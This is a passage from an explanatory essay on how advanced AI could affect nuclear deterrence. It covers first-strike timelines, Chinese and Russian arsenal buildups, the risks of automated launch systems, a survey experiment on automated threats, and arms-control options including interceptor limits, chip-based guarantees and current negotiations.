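Most of the systems in Pimpale's first-strike plan would take years to build, and a rival would notice at least some of them. Fearon and Pimpale both expect the rival to respond. Fearon thinks the rival would have plenty of cheap countermeasures, but Pimpale thinks the country with better AI would defeat each one faster than the rival could produce the next.

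Besides decoys and smuggled bombs, Fearon's answers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues include missiles that change course in flight. He also passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarines can't follow them. None of these answers requires advanced AI, but some are better than others. Qinghai Lake is only about 30 metres deep and covers less than 5,000 square kilometres, so a submarine would have much less room to hide there than in the sea.

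Pimpale agrees that building more weapons would work at first, because countries already know how to make warheads and missiles. He is more worried about later rounds of the buildup, when the leader's costs keep falling and its rival's don't. He also accepts that the rival's countermeasures can work well if the AI gap is small.

### How long each measure takes

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that defence planning depends on how fast a country builds weapons and how fast the science that might defeat them advances. AI could speed up the science and leave the pace of weapons building almost unchanged.

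| Measure | Who would take it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Send out more submarines and mobile launchers | Weaker side | Hours to days |
| Hide a few hundred miles of road from satellites | Weaker side | Months (Pimpale) |
| Add 300 warheads at China's average pace since 2020 | Weaker side | 4 to 5 years |
| Build the first submarine of a new class | Weaker side | 5 to 7 years with AI (Pimpale), 11 years for the Columbia class |
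| Modify an existing warhead | Weaker side | About 10 years (Generous and colleagues) |
| Build a satellite surveillance network | Leader | 2 to 4 years (Pimpale) |
| Build defences against a weakened retaliation | Leader | 3 to 5 years (Pimpale) |

The weaker side can hide and disperse its weapons long before the leader finishes its satellites, but it probably can't replace its submarines in time. Fearon is therefore right about the first round. The leader's timelines are the least certain in the table, because they assume that AI speeds up production in ways nobody has yet demonstrated.

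After the first round, how long the weaker side is exposed depends partly on whether it plans ahead. Suppose it needs six months to introduce a new kind of decoy, and the leader needs two years to learn to recognise it. If the weaker side starts work on each decoy only after the last one fails, it is exposed for six months out of every thirty, or a fifth of the time. If AI cuts the leader's time to six months, the weaker side is exposed half the time. It can avoid these gaps by having the next decoy ready before the last one fails, provided it can develop decoys as fast as the leader learns to recognise them.

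Generous and colleagues recommend something similar for the United States. They doubt that modifying existing weapons could keep up with AI, so they want the country to prepare a wide range of other ways to retaliate, including some it has developed but chosen not to deploy. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

Their evidence that AI can suddenly speed up science comes mostly from computing. For example, they estimate that at the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the hardest protein structures would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An advance like that could help a country write software that recognises decoys, but it would help less with building and launching thousands of satellites. The leader's armed forces would also have to learn to use whatever its AI designed, which Perry World House expects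 them to do slowly.

### China's warheads and Russia's new weapons

China and Russia are already strengthening their nuclear forces. According to US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026), China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by early 2026. That is an increase of about 65 warheads a year. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding nearly 100 a year.

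More warheads make a disarming strike harder, but not dramatically. Suppose a strike misses 10% of China's warheads and missile defences stop 99% of those. The attacker would have about a 54% chance of avoiding any hits if China had 620 warheads, and a 37% chance if it had 1,000. Because China seems to store most of its warheads apart from their missiles, it could probably improve its odds sooner by loading and dispersing the warheads it has than by building more.

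China hasn't fully explained why it wants more nuclear weapons. In 2023 its foreign ministry described its nuclear policy as stable and predictable, according to Bloomberg's *US, China Held Nuclear Arms Talks Before Xi-Biden Meeting* (2023). Perry World House thinks China's motives are still unclear, and sees its missile test over the Pacific in July 2026 as a reminder of that. American missile defence is probably one concern. Russian and Chinese officials discussed missile defence in November 2025, when both governments were worried about Golden Dome, according to VTC News' *Nga*.

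Russia has been much more open about its reasons. In March 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists the main ones as nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones, hypersonic gliders and a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia put its first gliders into service in December 2019. In October 2025 it announced successful tests of the cruise missile, Burevestnik, and the underwater drone, Poseidon.

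Fearon cites Poseidon as an example of how a country can get around missile defence. Pimpale is sceptical because Poseidon can attack only coastal targets, and a defender could detect it with sonar near major ports and destroy it with ordinary torpedoes. Relying on ordinary torpedoes seems optimistic if Poseidon can travel at 100 knots, as Russia claims, since most are only about half as fast.

These weapons also took a long time to develop. The gliders entered service 17 years after the United States left the treaty, and Russia was still testing Poseidon 23 years after the withdrawal. Russia could take its time because American defences stayed small, but its record suggests that exotic weapons are a poor answer to a threat that might arrive in three years.

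Neither country has cited AI as a reason for its build-up. Putin gave his speech more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and China began building its large new silo fields by 2021. So the build-ups aren't evidence that governments already fear an AI-enabled first strike, although they would give both countries some protection against one.

### The dangers of the quickest answers

A frightened government could also change its launch procedures, which is faster and cheaper than building anything. It could adopt launch on warning, give more officers the authority to fire, or let a computer order retaliation. Each change makes a disarming strike harder but also raises the risk of accidental war.

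During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. A country that relies on launching within minutes has less time for that kind of doubt. A country that is behind in AI may also have worse warning systems, so the government with the strongest reason to launch on warning might have the least reliable warnings.

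The Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which may still exist in some form. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand.

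A fully automatic system would remove the officer, who might be the only person left to notice a mistake. Keeping the officer helps less if people trust the computer too much to question it. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike on a city could not be undone. Such a system would also be hard to train or test, because there is almost no data from real nuclear wars.

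If both wars would be equally bad, automation makes a country safer only if it is more likely to prevent a nuclear attack in a given year than to start a war by mistake. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, so the chance of preventing one is probably tiny. Nobody knows how to show that the chance of starting a war by mistake is even smaller. If that chance were one in a thousand per year, the chance of an accidental war over 50 years would be about 5%.

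Automation also wouldn't solve the main problem that better sensors create, which is that an attacker could find and destroy a country's missiles. It could help if missiles survived but the attack killed the country's leaders or cut their communications.

### Would people believe an automated threat?

Automated launch systems might also appeal to governments that want to intimidate others. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. An automated system would launch regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes the threat more effective.

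In one study, British participants were asked to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his orders.

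| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | The same, with milder wording | Each MP read both versions, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None found (about 39% in both versions) |
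| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down, with strong opposition rising from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the expected chance of an accident | Up more than 13 points | Up | None found |

Automation made the public think nuclear use was more likely. It didn't make the MPs think so, but it still made them less willing to defy Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat gave them a better excuse to back down. With only 117 MPs, a nine-point difference is about ten people.

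The experiment probably exaggerates how useful automation would be, because participants knew for certain that the system was on. A real government would wonder whether Putin was bluffing or could switch it off. Even with that certainty, 42% to 47% of the public in the first study supported defying him. But the results do suggest that if a weaker country automated its retaliation to protect itself from a first strike, its neighbours would have to worry that it might later use the same system to back up an invasion.

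### Why a leader might refuse limits

An agreement could spare both sides these risks, but the country ahead in AI may not want one. Pimpale argues that it would bargain based on the power it expects to have later, rather than its current power. If it expects its position to keep improving, it would accept a deal only if the deal offered more than waiting. To get an agreement, the weaker side might have to offer access to its markets and minerals, or give up claims to resources in space. Pimpale thinks the weaker side should usually accept such terms, since they would only get worse.

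The leader would also have to convince its rival that it would keep the deal. Pimpale suggests that the leader could put up collateral, such as military designs or AI models, which its rival would receive if the leader cheated. The collateral would have to grow with the gains from cheating. If cheating is worth 10 to the leader in the first year and that value doubles every year, collateral worth 50 is enough for three years but not for the fourth, when cheating is worth 80.

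This argument assumes that the leader is confident of staying ahead, but the recent record gives it little reason for confidence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. A leader that might be overtaken has more reason to accept limits that bind both sides. Such limits would also benefit a leader that stays ahead, because a rival that no longer launches on warning is less likely to destroy the leader's cities by mistake.

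China has fewer weapons than the United States and Russia, and it currently resists limits. It says its arsenal is far too small for it to negotiate on the same terms. That is understandable, since equal limits on future growth would lock in the other two countries' advantage.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI, and both are spread through so much of the economy and armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose other secrets. An inspector checking an AI model might learn how an army plans to use it and how a company makes its money, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

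Governments may be able to make military technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This also made the two easier to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe want leading countries and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would do this deliberately. Its members would put digital markers in military AI, run it on separate hardware and let auditors check that it met shared standards. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to buy advanced military AI, and companies would join to keep government customers.

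They acknowledge that the cartel would work only if any advantage from cheating were small and short-lived. That makes it least suitable for the case that matters most here, in which AI could help one country disarm another. A cheat could also leave the marker off. Markers on weapons wouldn't reveal much about the AI in Pimpale's scenario, which does ordinary engineering work such as designing cheaper satellites.

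### Limits on interceptors and satellites

It may be easier to limit the weapons that AI helps build than to limit AI. The 1972 missile defence treaty limited missile defences for decades. It originally allowed each superpower two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and it banned interceptors in space. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a new treaty on missile defence would be fairly feasible, because everyone can foresee that very good defences would weaken deterrence.

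A treaty could limit orbiting interceptors without banning missile defence completely. At the Congressional Budget Office's ratio of 780 orbiting interceptors per missile, a limit of 1,000 would provide some protection against a single North Korean missile, but not against a submarine firing ten. Other countries could count satellites by tracking them from the ground, but it would be harder to tell an interceptor from a communications satellite. Pimpale recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious satellites before inspections become urgent. Cheap production would also let a country exceed the limit quickly if it left the treaty.

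Surveillance satellites would be harder to restrict because countries use them to verify arms treaties. A satellite that can count mobile launchers for a treaty can also help an attacker find them. A limit on how often satellites could photograph an area might reduce this problem, but a country could break the limit just by changing its software.

### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie also examine how countries could make promises about AI itself. Each advanced AI chip would contain a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the chip had been used, or block uses that break agreed rules. Countries could use these chips to limit how much computing goes into training a model, to share access to the best models, or to let each side switch off much of the other's AI.

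Rivals would have to trust the chips first. One idea is to use two security processors, one made by each side, and shut the chip down if their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also take random chips apart. If they tested one in every thousand and a factory had tampered with 1,000 chips, their chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Testing three in every thousand would raise this to about 95%. That might deter someone who needs thousands of altered chips, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to copy a powerful model out of the system, because that might take only one.

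A more modest promise would be not to use AI to develop anything that threatens another country's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely hard to verify, because nobody knows in advance which inventions would threaten a deterrent. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. The weaker side could also be too far behind to respond by the time an unexpected threat appeared.

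The chips would probably arrive too late to help with AI short of AGI, unless AI progress slows. Countries would have to agree on a design, manufacture it and account for the ordinary chips they already own. Limits on interceptors could start sooner and would still matter if the chips failed.

### Where negotiations stand

Existing nuclear agreements are getting weaker. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each country inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming normally, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

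The New START treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. AP reported that American and Russian negotiators agreed to start talks quickly. In the same week, the United States accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denied.

Governments have found it easier to agree on AI's role in launch decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia hasn't. The American and Chinese statement is not binding and provides no way to check compliance. It also leaves both countries free to use AI to find submarines, design interceptors or analyse warnings of an attack, and these uses affect whether a deterrent survives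 much more.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable for binding talks on cutting their arsenals (El Balad's *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that it was psychologically hard for a leader to give up half of 4,000 weapons (Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

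Smaller steps look more likely. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea the Chinese side raised first, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the United States, China and Russia tell one another before they test missiles. Russia already exchanges such warnings with both the United States and China, and China voluntarily warned the United States before its Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026.

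The think tank's most ambitious proposal is for all three countries to voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept that, since it has fewer than 600 launchers and bombers by Kristensen and Korda's count. But the limit would restrict the weaker side's ability to deploy more missiles, which is one of its most dependable answers to a first strike, while leaving the leader free to build interceptors and sensors. The superpowers avoided this problem in 1972 by limiting missiles and missile defences at the same time.
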